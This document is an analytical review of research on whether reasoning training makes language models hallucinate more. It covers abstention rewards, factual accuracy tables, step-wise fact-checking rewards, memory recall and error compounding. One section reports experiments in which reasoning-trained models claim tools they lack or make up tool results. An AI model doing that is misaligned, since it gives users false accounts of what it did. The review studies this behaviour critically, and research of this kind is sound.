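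With this change, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems, up from 8%, and on 99% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9%. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school problems and from 57% to 50% on harder competition problems, but stayed at 72% on MATH-500. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly learned to abstain until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training.

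These results show that a small change in the reward can restore abstention, but not that it teaches a model to recognise its own ignorance, as Shi and colleagues claim. Suppose a model assigns probability $u$ to a problem being unanswerable, and its answer would be right with probability $p$ if the problem has one. Under their reward, the expected reward is $(1-u)p$ for answering and $u$ for abstaining. A question about someone's birthday obviously has an answer, so $u$ is zero and abstaining earns nothing, however small $p$ is. Their factual test used questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%. All of their accuracy tests were in mathematics. In a manually checked sample of the altered problems used for training, only about 87% met the standard for a good unanswerable question.

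Rewarding abstention on ordinary questions would address ignorance more directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) adds a reward for "I don't know" to RLVR and reports that a moderate reward significantly reduces wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) turns the threshold rule into a training reward. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15, a wrong one −0.85 and an abstention 0. Such rewards can fail. In earlier work that Moon reviews, one group's models ended up abstaining on everything, and in another case training left decisions to answer or abstain insensitive to the stated threshold.

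### Factual accuracy after three kinds of training

A loss of abstention would raise the hallucination ratio without reducing the number of right answers. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, looked instead for a fall in the number of right answers. They gave released reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts two sets of closed-book questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA. The 17,944 TriviaQA questions are easier and normally come with a passage of text, which Yao and colleagues left out. Another model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether each answer was correct.

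The reasoning models fall into three groups by how they were trained: reinforcement learning alone, distillation alone, or, as with R1, fine-tuning on reasoning traces followed by reinforcement learning.

| Reasoning model | Compared with | SimpleQA accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning** | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3, instruction-tuned | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
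| Qwen3-32B | Itself with reasoning off | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| GLM-4-Z1-9B | GLM-4-9B, instruction-tuned | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Its base model | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| **Reinforcement learning alone** | | | |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Its base model | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| DeepMath-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
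| **Distillation alone** | | | |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Its base model | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models from the combined route became more accurate on both tests. Reinforcement learning alone lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons, and MiMo-7B lost about two thirds of its correct answers on TriviaQA. Every distilled model averaged lower on the two tests than its counterpart. The drop ranged from 0.4 points for Qwen3-14B to 9.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B, whose average fell from 35.2% to 25.6%.

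The training probably didn't erase the facts. Yao and colleagues measured how far training had moved the weights of four models. DeepMath-Zero's weights moved the least, on average nearly 300 times less than GLM-4-Z1-32B's, yet DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA while GLM-4-Z1-32B gained almost 3. This suggests that DeepMath-Zero still holds many facts it no longer produces, though it isn't proof, because small changes to weights can have large effects.

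Two faults in the traces explain part of the loss. In flaw repetition, a model repeats the same mistaken idea in slightly different words, sometimes until it runs out of space. When asked what one character says to another in an episode of *House of the Dragon*, DeepMath-Zero repeated an invented line about living in fear and never gave an answer. In think-answer mismatch, the final answer differs from the conclusion of the trace. A distilled model asked to name the founder of the Red Hot Peppers concluded in its trace that it was Freddie Keppard but answered Fred Hager.

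On TriviaQA, 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers showed flaw repetition and 4.3% showed think-answer mismatch. For GLM-4-Z1-32B, the figures were 5.8% and 1.0%. A distilled Qwen model had the most repetition, at 17.9%, but few mismatches. DeepMath-Zero got 65.6% of the questions wrong, so the two faults affected at most about 12% of all questions. Even if it would have answered all of those correctly without the faults, they would account for only 12 of the 20 points it lost. Some of these failures also aren't strictly hallucinations, since a model that never finishes its trace hasn't given a false answer.

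Calibration also got worse in some models. Yao and colleagues asked each model the same question ten times, took the most common answer, and used its share of the ten as the model's confidence. The calibration error, which is the average gap between this confidence and actual accuracy, rose from 0.114 to 0.156 in DeepMath-Zero, from 0.110 to 0.183 in Qwen3-14B, and from 0.112 to 0.127 in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. It fell from 0.146 to 0.120 in GLM-4-Z1-32B. A badly calibrated model will abstain on the wrong questions even if the scoring rewards abstention.

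Yao and colleagues also claim that the damaged models' hidden states, the internal activations that a separate classifier can read, lose information about the models' uncertainty. The evidence for this is unreliable because nine of the ten classifier scores they report are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies, which suggests an error in the table.

### Why another comparison found that R1 hallucinates more

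Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, also compared DeepSeek-R1 with the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-V3, and R1 did worse on all three benchmarks. It answered 45.2% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully, against 53.0% for V3. On HalluQA, a Chinese test scored in the same way, R1 got 51.1% and V3 59.1%. In HaluEval-QA, a model has to pick the correct answer to a question from two candidates, and R1's accuracy was 51.8%, against 70.6% for V3.

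Distillation lowered scores in both papers, but their results for R1 differ, most likely because their tests measure different abilities. SimpleQA and TriviaQA test whether a model can produce a fact, and a long trace gives it more chances to find one. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. HaluEval-QA supplies the right answer and tests whether the model can recognise it. R1 could therefore improve at producing facts and get worse at rejecting falsehoods.

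Both results could also be true if R1 abstains less often than V3. Yao and colleagues report only accuracy, and Li and Ng count untruthful answers. Both measures can rise when a model attempts more questions. R1 would then resemble o3, which gave more right answers and more wrong ones than o1 on PersonQA. Neither paper reports how often R1 and V3 abstained, so this explanation is a guess.

The HaluEval-QA scores are doubtful in any case. Random guessing would score 50%, so R1 did barely better than chance. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6% and R1-Distill-Llama-8B 14.6%, which is too low to be explained by lack of knowledge alone. Some outputs were probably counted as errors because they were unusable, for example when the model didn't state its choice in the expected form. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B also scored below chance, at 38.4%, so the problem isn't specific to reasoning models.

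In the same table, however, OpenAI's o1 beat the chat model GPT-4o on all three benchmarks, with 62.4% against 59.0% on TruthfulQA, 70.2% against 62.6% on HaluEval-QA, and 56.0% against 53.1% on HalluQA. This is hard to reconcile with a general claim that reasoning training causes hallucination.

Li and Ng give a theoretical explanation of the damage, based on a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability $p$, the variance of its learning signal divided by the square of the signal's average is $(1-p)/p$. This ratio is 1 when the model is right half the time and 99 when it is right 1% of the time, so training on hard questions is very noisy. They also argue that a model has to keep trying varied answers to find one that earns a reward, which increases the risk of false answers. Finally, a model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns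 a reward, so it gets no signal to change.

The last point explains why training may fail to remove an error, not how it would add one. The argument about variety could explain added errors, but it is hard to reconcile with the finding by Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning narrowed the range of problems a model could solve when given many attempts.

### Rewarding each step for being true

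Li and Ng's remedy is to check the facts in the trace as well as the final answer. Their method, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), splits the trace into sentences $z_1, \dots, z_N$ and has a second model compare each one with relevant Wikipedia text. A sentence scores +1 if the text supports it, −1 if the text contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. The reward for the whole response is

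$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{\text{fact}}(z_j)$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A trace with three supported sentences, one contradicted and one neutral earns 1.4 with a right answer and 0.4 with a wrong one.

FSPO also changes which parts of a response training encourages. Ordinary training gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a false sentence in a successful trace becomes more likely. FSPO reverses the sign of the advantage for that sentence, which makes it less likely. It also reverses the sign for a true sentence in an unsuccessful trace, so that training doesn't discourage a correct fact because of a later mistake.

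Li and Ng trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 questions that require combining several facts. The model's scores rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA, and from 39.5% to 52.0% on HalluQA. Its accuracy on MATH-500 also rose, from 35.7% to 75.5%.

Comparing FSPO with the untrained base model exaggerates the benefit of checking facts, because any training on question answering would teach the model the expected answer format. A fairer comparison is with a model trained on the same data but rewarded only for the final answer. FSPO beat that model too, on both HaluEval-QA and MATH-500, and its traces were more factual at a similar length. The gain probably comes from better use of what the base model already stored. The 2,000 training questions are unlikely to have taught it many new facts that the benchmarks test, and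 using 4,000 or 8,000 questions brought no further improvement on HaluEval-QA. FSPO needs a reference text for every factual question, which limits where developers can apply it.

### Inventing tools that don't exist

A language model can often call external tools, such as a calculator or a weather service, by writing a command in a set format. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning training makes models invent such tools. Their benchmark has 296 pairs of requests. In one test, the user asks the model to use a named tool, but the prompt provides no tools. In the other, the request needs a tool that is missing, and the prompt offers an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The only correct response is to say that the right tool isn't available. DeepSeek-R1 judged the responses, counting one as a hallucination if the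 model claimed to have the tool, made up a result or misused the irrelevant tool.

These tests are useful because they don't depend on facts from pretraining. The prompt shows which tools exist, so gaps in the base model's knowledge can't explain why a model invents a tool.

Yin and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, and used reinforcement learning to train it to reason before calling tools. Its hallucination rate rose from 34.8% to 90.2% with no tools available, and from 54.7% to 100% with an irrelevant tool. The model might simply have learned always to call a tool, so they also trained the same model only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that involve no tools. Both hallucination rates still rose steadily as the model got better at math.

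A general decline in following instructions doesn't seem to be the cause. After the tool training, the model's score on an instruction-following test fell only from 62.4 to 59.8, and the model got better at calling tools that did exist.

To separate the effect of reasoning from that of reinforcement learning, Yin and colleagues repeated the tool training without requiring the model to reason first. The hallucination rate with no tools available then rose only from 34.8% to 41.4%. They conclude that the increase is most closely associated with the reasoning step, rather than with reinforcement learning in general. But the model that reasoned first also learned much more of the task. Its average training reward rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other model's reached only 0.28. A model trained without reasoning might also have invented many tools if it had learned the task equally well.

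In these experiments, switching reasoning on without changing a model's weights did less harm than the tool training. With no tools available, Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4%, a difference of four requests, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 5.1% to 8.8%. With an irrelevant tool, Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8% and Qwen3-32B's from 46.6% to 50.7%. Apart from the 20-point jump in Qwen3-8B, these increases were far smaller than those caused by the tool training.

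It is unclear why the errors spread from mathematics to tools. After the GSM8K training, the model's internal representations of mathematics problems stayed close to the original ones, with a similarity above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the similarity for tool requests fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers. The training may have damaged the representations of tool requests by neglecting tools, but neglect can't be the whole explanation, because when Yin and colleagues trained the model on tools instead, its representations of tool requests and mathematics problems shifted by about the same amount.

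They tried two remedies on the model with the 90.2% rate. Instructing it not to use any tools that the prompt didn't provide had almost no effect. The other remedy was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The better responses admitted that a tool was missing instead of inventing it, and used a tool when it was available instead of refusing.

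| | No tools available | Irrelevant tool | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After reasoning training | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| With the added instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| After DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

DPO removed about 62% of the added hallucinations but also 48% of the added reward. Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility", but two remedies tested on one small model are too little evidence for that claim. In the mathematics experiments of Shi and colleagues, changing a tenth of the training data restored most of the missing abstentions and lowered accuracy by a few points. Rewarding abstention during reasoning training may sacrifice less performance than repairing the model afterwards.

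### The case for blaming the recipe

The main reply to this view is that the fullest form of reasoning training seems to improve factual accuracy. All four combined-route models that Yao and colleagues tested improved on both SimpleQA and TriviaQA. If reasoning training were harmful in itself, these models should have done worse, since they went through more of it than the distilled models.

The blog post *Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?* similarly argues that reasoning is probably not the cause of the rising hallucination rates in OpenAI's models, because GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, also came to decline fewer questions and make more errors. GPT-4.5 declined less often too, but hallucinated less. The post infers that OpenAI changed something elsewhere in its training. The argument is based on published scores, not experiments, but it is a reasonable warning against attributing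 every change in a reasoning model to reasoning.

The accuracy gains are less conclusive than they look. Only GLM-4-Z1-32B was compared with its own base model, and it gained 0.6 points on SimpleQA, or about 26 questions. The Qwen3-32B comparison switches reasoning on and off in the same weights, so it doesn't measure the effect of training. The remaining two comparisons use instruction-tuned models. R1's gains of 4.7 and 2.2 points are the best evidence, but DeepSeek also trained R1 on material unrelated to reasoning and rewarded it for helpfulness. Those additions, rather than the order of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, might have protected its factual accuracy.

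The training that improved R1's recall of facts also didn't stop it from making up tools when it should have declined. R1 invented tools more often than V3 did, at 17.6% against 10.8% when no tools were available and 42.6% against 33.8% when given an irrelevant one. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 showed the same pattern at lower rates, with 4.4% for the reasoning version and 1.0% for the instruction-tuned version when no tools were available.

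To establish which part of the training matters, researchers would have to train the same base model with each method, on the same data, and count abstentions separately from errors. Yao and colleagues trained no models and acknowledge that their comparisons lack such controls.

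## The view that reasoning recovers facts a short answer misses

Supporters of this view argue that writing a reasoning trace helps a model retrieve stored facts that a short answer misses, though they accept that it can't supply facts the weights lack. If they are right, many factual errors occur because the model fails to retrieve a fact it has stored, and reasoning should reduce these errors.

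It is easy to believe that reasoning helps with the question about Picasso and Pink Floyd, where the model has to combine two facts. It is more surprising that it helps with a single-hop question, which needs only one. *Thinking to recall*, a Google Research blog post (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026), gives the example of the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model either stored the year or didn't, so it isn't obvious what a reasoning trace could contribute.

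### Switching reasoning on and off

The paper behind the post, *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), tested three hybrid models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B) with reasoning on and off. Half of the 2,000 questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA. The other half came from EntityQuestions, which uses templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" From EntityQuestions, Gekhman and colleagues kept only questions about authors, spouses, record labels and manufacturers, because these have many possible answers and are hard to guess. They sampled up to 100 answers per question in each mode.

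Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, often by more with many attempts than with one. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k.

A large gap at $k = 100$ has to come mostly from correct answers that the model almost never gives without reasoning, because repeated attempts make up for poor odds. Suppose a short answer is right 5% of the time and reasoning raises this to 20%. The gap is 15 points for one attempt, but it almost disappears after 100, when the short answers reach 99.4%. If the short answer is right only once in 1,000 attempts, pass@100 is just 9.5%. Gekhman and colleagues call these rarely given answers "effectively unreachable", although 100 samples can't distinguish a very rare answer from an impossible one.

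In mathematics, Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with the base model catching up as the number of attempts increased. The two results are compatible because the comparisons differ. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, and both versions wrote out their reasoning. The comparison here is between the same weights with and without reasoning.

The gain doesn't seem to come from breaking questions into steps. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions are single-hop, and reasoning helped no more on the complex questions than on the simple ones. The margins of error are wide because there are so few complex questions, but a much larger gain on them would probably have been visible.

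### Extra computation without any content

One explanation is that the reasoning trace helps whatever its content. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer trace gives it more computation before it answers. Gekhman and colleagues call this the computational buffer effect. To test it, they replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer.

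| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one attempt | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own traces | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The last row excludes 2.5% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions and 3.9% of the EntityQuestions ones, so it isn't exactly comparable to the others. The filler still seems to account for roughly three quarters of the single-attempt gain on SimpleQA-Verified and more on EntityQuestions.

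The model might simply work better in reasoning mode, for example because it saw that mode more often in training. Gekhman and colleagues checked this by keeping reasoning mode on but writing "Let me think." only once. The model did consistently better when the phrase was repeated, so the length itself helps.

The Pennington question is an example of the pattern. With reasoning off, the model answered 2019, but the correct year is 2018. It answered correctly when given its own trace, although the trace only restated the question and planned a web search that the model couldn't run. It also answered correctly with the repeated filler, but not with the single sentence. Luck could explain one example, so the averages are better evidence.

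More filler isn't always better. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew until the length reached about 2,048 tokens, then fell at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384.

The filler contains no information about the answers, so any additional correct answers must come from information already in the model's weights. Reasoning therefore helps the model retrieve more of that information without adding to it.

### Recalling related facts

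Filler never fully matched the model's own traces, so the content of the traces must also matter. Gekhman and colleagues read the traces and found few logical derivations. The model mostly listed candidate answers, recalled related facts or described a search it would run. They suspected that the related facts make the answer easier to retrieve, as thinking of one thing can remind a person of another, and called this factual priming.

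They tested the idea by extracting the facts from each trace and deleting any that repeated the question or revealed the answer. They then gave the remaining facts back to the model, either in place of the trace with reasoning on or as extra text in the prompt with reasoning off. In both cases they compared the result with meaningless text of similar length, to control for extra computation.

The facts outperformed the meaningless text in both versions and restored most of the pass@k gain from reasoning. On EntityQuestions, replacing the trace with a list of facts worked as well as full reasoning and used far fewer tokens.

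One question was to name the tenth King of Nepal. With reasoning off, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong answer, Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed all ten kings and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The filter then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and left the first nine. With reasoning off again, the model answered correctly when the prompt included this filtered list, but named the seventh king when the prompt included meaningless text of the same length instead.

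This example involves more than association, however. Once the model has listed nine kings in order, it only has to recall who came next. It no longer has to count, so the question is arguably not a pure test of recall.

A second concern is that the filter removed only statements linking the answer to the question, so the answer's name could still appear elsewhere in the list. Gekhman and colleagues therefore repeated the test without any fact that mentioned the answer. The benefit shrank, but the facts still worked considerably better than meaningless text.

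The experiment shows that related facts help a model when they are already in its context. It doesn't show how much the original traces depended on those facts, since filler alone produced most of the single-attempt gain. The effects of facts and filler evidently overlap, so their shares of the gain can't simply be added. Unlike filler, priming also carries the risk that the model will recall false facts, which make a wrong final answer more likely.

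### Missing facts and facts the model can't retrieve

Reasoning can recover many facts only if models store many that they don't produce directly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the club where the band Oasis played its first gig.

They tested storage and knowledge separately. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to just before the answer, and asked it to continue the text or answer a question about it without thinking. A fact counted as stored if the model was usually right on either task. It counted as known if the model, without the passage, was right in more than half of its graded responses to each of four questions. Two of these asked, in different words, where Oasis first played, and two asked which band first played at that club.

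The table shows the results for six of the models, as percentages of all facts except in the last column. The last column is calculated from the others and gives the share of stored facts that the model couldn't recall directly but could recall after thinking.

| | Stored | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Stored but never recalled | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 64% |
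| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5 | 66.4 | 13.0 | 18.1 | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 (prompted to think) | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B (prompted to think) | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 21% |
| Gemma 3 4B (prompted to think) | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 11% |

By this measure, GPT-5 stored nearly every fact but couldn't directly recall about a third of them. In the models with reasoning training, thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that direct answers missed, but less than 20% of the facts that failed the storage test. Storage should matter less if the models were mostly deriving or guessing answers.

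Thinking also helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and directly recalled 63.3% of those stored facts, and thinking added 20.1 points. For the most-visited fifth, the model stored 99.5% of the facts and directly recalled 84.6% of those, and thinking added 11.3 points.

The definitions exaggerate the gap between storage and recall, because a fact counts as stored after one success but doesn't count as known if the model fails a single question. In the larger models, 40–50% of the failures involved only the reversed questions, so a user asking in the usual direction would often get the right answer. The passages average 116 words and may give the model clues as well as help it recall its training text.

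Near-complete storage doesn't contradict the bound Kalai and colleagues derived either, because that bound concerns facts that appear once or never in the training text. Even a little-visited Wikipedia page is prominent compared with a stranger's birthday.

Models' internal activations also suggest that they encode some facts that repeated short answers don't produce. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 short answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier on other questions to judge from a model's internal activations whether an answer was correct, and added the true answer to the candidates if the model hadn't produced it. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though it never appeared in the 1,000 samples.

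### Training a model to search its memory

Developers train reasoning models mostly on mathematics and code, which may not teach them to search their memory well. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found a small sign of this. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 points on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. The added instruction didn't help the model with mathematics.

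They then trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning on TriviaQA questions. An exact answer earned 1 point, a response containing the right answer earned half a point, and a response in the wrong format lost a tenth of a point. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on unseen TriviaQA questions and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions. On SimpleQA, the rise from 3.5% to 4.1% was not statistically significant.

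These figures include correct answers given in a slightly different form. Under exact matching, accuracy rose from 36.5% to 63.6% on TriviaQA and from 1.8% to 3.3% on SimpleQA, where the gain was small but statistically significant. Much of the TriviaQA gain must come from learning the expected format, and the same may be true of SimpleQA.

It is also unclear whether the model learned to search. Its traces grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and where training corrected an error, the right answer often just appeared earlier in the trace. The reward gives no credit for "I don't know", which creates the incentive to guess that supporters of the second view blame for hallucinations. The accuracy figures don't show how many abstentions training turned into wrong answers.

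The current version of *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) objects that Ma and Hewitt don't separate better access to stored facts from exposure to new ones during training. In its own experiment, a model trained on rare facts was then able to produce common facts of a different kind that it had previously failed to produce. This suggests that training does improve access to stored facts.

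Recall can improve without a reasoning trace. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three instruction-tuned models to answer directly, and removed any test question about a fact in the training data. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions and from 63.5% to 69.9% on TriviaQA. Both gains were larger than those from prompting the original model to reason. The trained model's accuracy on SimpleQA fell slightly, from 5.4% to 4.7%.

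With 256 attempts, the untrained models could usually produce the facts that training had brought out. Training had mainly made right answers that the models rarely sampled into their first choice. Better training for short answers might therefore provide some of the benefit that users now get from a long trace, at least for facts that the model already produces occasionally. Training failed on SimpleQA, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this was because the untrained models rarely gave a right answer to reward.

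### Which models gain

Gekhman and colleagues report that less capable models benefited more from reasoning, and infer that these models have more hidden knowledge. Their measure is a weighted average of the relative gain. If $p_k$ is pass@k with reasoning on and $q_k$ is pass@k with reasoning off, it is

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{5050}\sum_{k=1}^{100} k\left(\frac{p_k}{q_k} - 1\right)$$

The weight $k$ makes large numbers of attempts count most, and 5,050 is the sum of the weights. Dividing by the score with reasoning off favours weak models, since a rise from 5% to 10% counts as a gain of 100% and a rise from 50% to 60% as 20%. The comparison also covers just three models, all fairly capable.

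The trend doesn't continue to the smallest models. In Ma and Hewitt's tests, reasoning raised TriviaQA accuracy from 45.2% to 60.1% for GPT-OSS-20B but only from 11.8% to 12.7% for a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, a smaller gain even in relative terms. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, Gemma 3 4B recovered a far smaller share of its stored facts than GPT-5 did.

Reasoning training probably matters as well as size. The Gemma models had none and only followed a prompt to think step by step. *From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast between two models of about the same size. On TriviaQA, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 50.9% to 60.1%, while a prompt to reason left the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B at about 51%. The prompts included a few retrieved facts, so this wasn't a closed-book test, and the two models also differ in pretraining.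 Still, if learning to use a reasoning trace is part of reasoning training, that training could make a model both better at recalling facts and more inclined to guess.

### Finding the answer and choosing it

As in mathematics, a high pass@k can come from lucky guesses, and the model may be unable to pick out the right one. Suppose a question has 20 plausible years as answers. If short answers always give the same wrong year, pass@100 is zero. If reasoning spreads the guesses evenly over all 20, pass@100 rises to 99.4%, but a single answer is right only 5% of the time. Dragoi and colleagues show that pass@k can be written as an average over different levels of reliability, with most of the weight on the low ones.

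Taking the most common answer doesn't solve this. Yang and colleagues found that voting among 32 short answers was only marginally more accurate than a single one. Reasoning may even make agreement a worse guide. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that agreement among samples separated right from wrong answers less well with reasoning on, although the tests were multiple-choice. A model's internal activations may be more useful. In the *Inside-Out* experiments, using the classifier to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy by a relative 12%.

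Calderon and colleagues provide the best evidence that reasoning does more than make a model's guesses more varied. They asked each question eight times and counted how often the model was right. In the models with reasoning training, thinking raised both the share of questions answered correctly at least once and the share answered correctly nearly every time. More varied guessing alone can't raise both. In the Gemma models from 4B upwards, prompting the model to think raised the first share and lowered the second, as one would expect from more varied guessing.

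When each question is asked only once, the benefit of reasoning varies widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained about 7 points on SimpleQA-Verified. Qwen3-32B nearly doubled its pass@k on that benchmark, but it gained less than 1 point on the full SimpleQA when Yao and colleagues compared single answers.

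## Whether an early mistake carries through to the answer

A reasoning model generates each token of its trace based on all the text before it, including its own mistakes. If one early mistake usually ruins the answer, a small weakness in the base model will do more damage over a long trace than in a short answer. If the model usually corrects its mistakes, or if its answer doesn't depend on them, a trace can contain several false statements and still end with the right answer.

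### The compounding argument

Suppose that a trace has $n$ steps, that each step goes wrong with probability $e$ regardless of the others, and that one wrong step is enough to ruin the answer. Then

$$P(\text{right answer}) = (1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% per step, a trace of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and the chance of success falls to one half at 69 steps. Cutting the error rate to 0.5%, a change that is hard to notice in a short answer, doubles that length to about 138 steps. This is the simplest reason to expect the success of long traces to depend on the accuracy of the base model.

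Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, uses the argument against all language models that write one token after another. In a March 2024 interview, he called independence "a very strong assumption" but still concluded that errors accumulate exponentially (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He still called such models "doomed" in September 2025 (PPC Land, *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*). In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues derived a related result for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Errors accumulate as a task requires more operations, whether these run in parallel or one after another.

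The formula leaves out correction. If a model catches and repairs a share $c$ of its errors as it makes them, the chance of success becomes $(1-e(1-c))^n$. With $e$ at 1% and $c$ at 90%, a 100-step chain succeeds about 90% of the time. This correction only postpones the decline, and a 1,000-step chain succeeds about 37% of the time.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes an alternative in which a trace that has gone wrong can return to the right track at any later step. If it does so with probability $r$ per step, simple algebra gives the chance of being on track after $n$ steps:

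$$\frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}(1-e-r)^n$$

This levels off at $r/(e+r)$ instead of falling to zero. The table compares the formulas.

| Steps | $e$ = 1%, no correction | $e$ = 0.5%, no correction | $e$ = 1%, 90% repaired at once | $e$ = 1%, 10% chance of recovery per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 99% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 90% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.7% | 37% | 91% |

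In a long trace, the ability to recover from an error later matters far more than the error rate. Miranda's post has no results yet, but it proposes testing which formula fits systems in which a program, such as a proof checker, verifies the model's output. Closed-book questions have no such checker. A model can check a sum by redoing it, but it can check a birthday only by trying to recall the date again from the same weights.

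### Which steps carry the risk

The compounding formula gives every step the same error rate. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the risk comes from a few key tokens. They cite a measurement in which about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context, and they propose one error rate for these tokens and a much lower one for the rest. If 90 tokens in a 1,000-token text are key, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and the others are always right, the whole text is right 40% of the time. If all 1,000 tokens had a 1% chance of being wrong, the figure would be 0.004%.

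That change alone only slows the exponential decline. The decline stops being exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, which Arbuzov and colleagues assume but haven't measured. They also describe the share of key tokens as stable, but then the number would grow in proportion to the text's length. Their paper combines other people's findings and doesn't fit the formula to any data.

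Their argument is more useful on which errors a second attempt can fix. Reasoning slips tend to vary between samples, while a gap in knowledge tends to produce the same error every time. Checking should therefore help more with slips than with missing facts, which fits the view that reasoning can't exceed what the base model knows.

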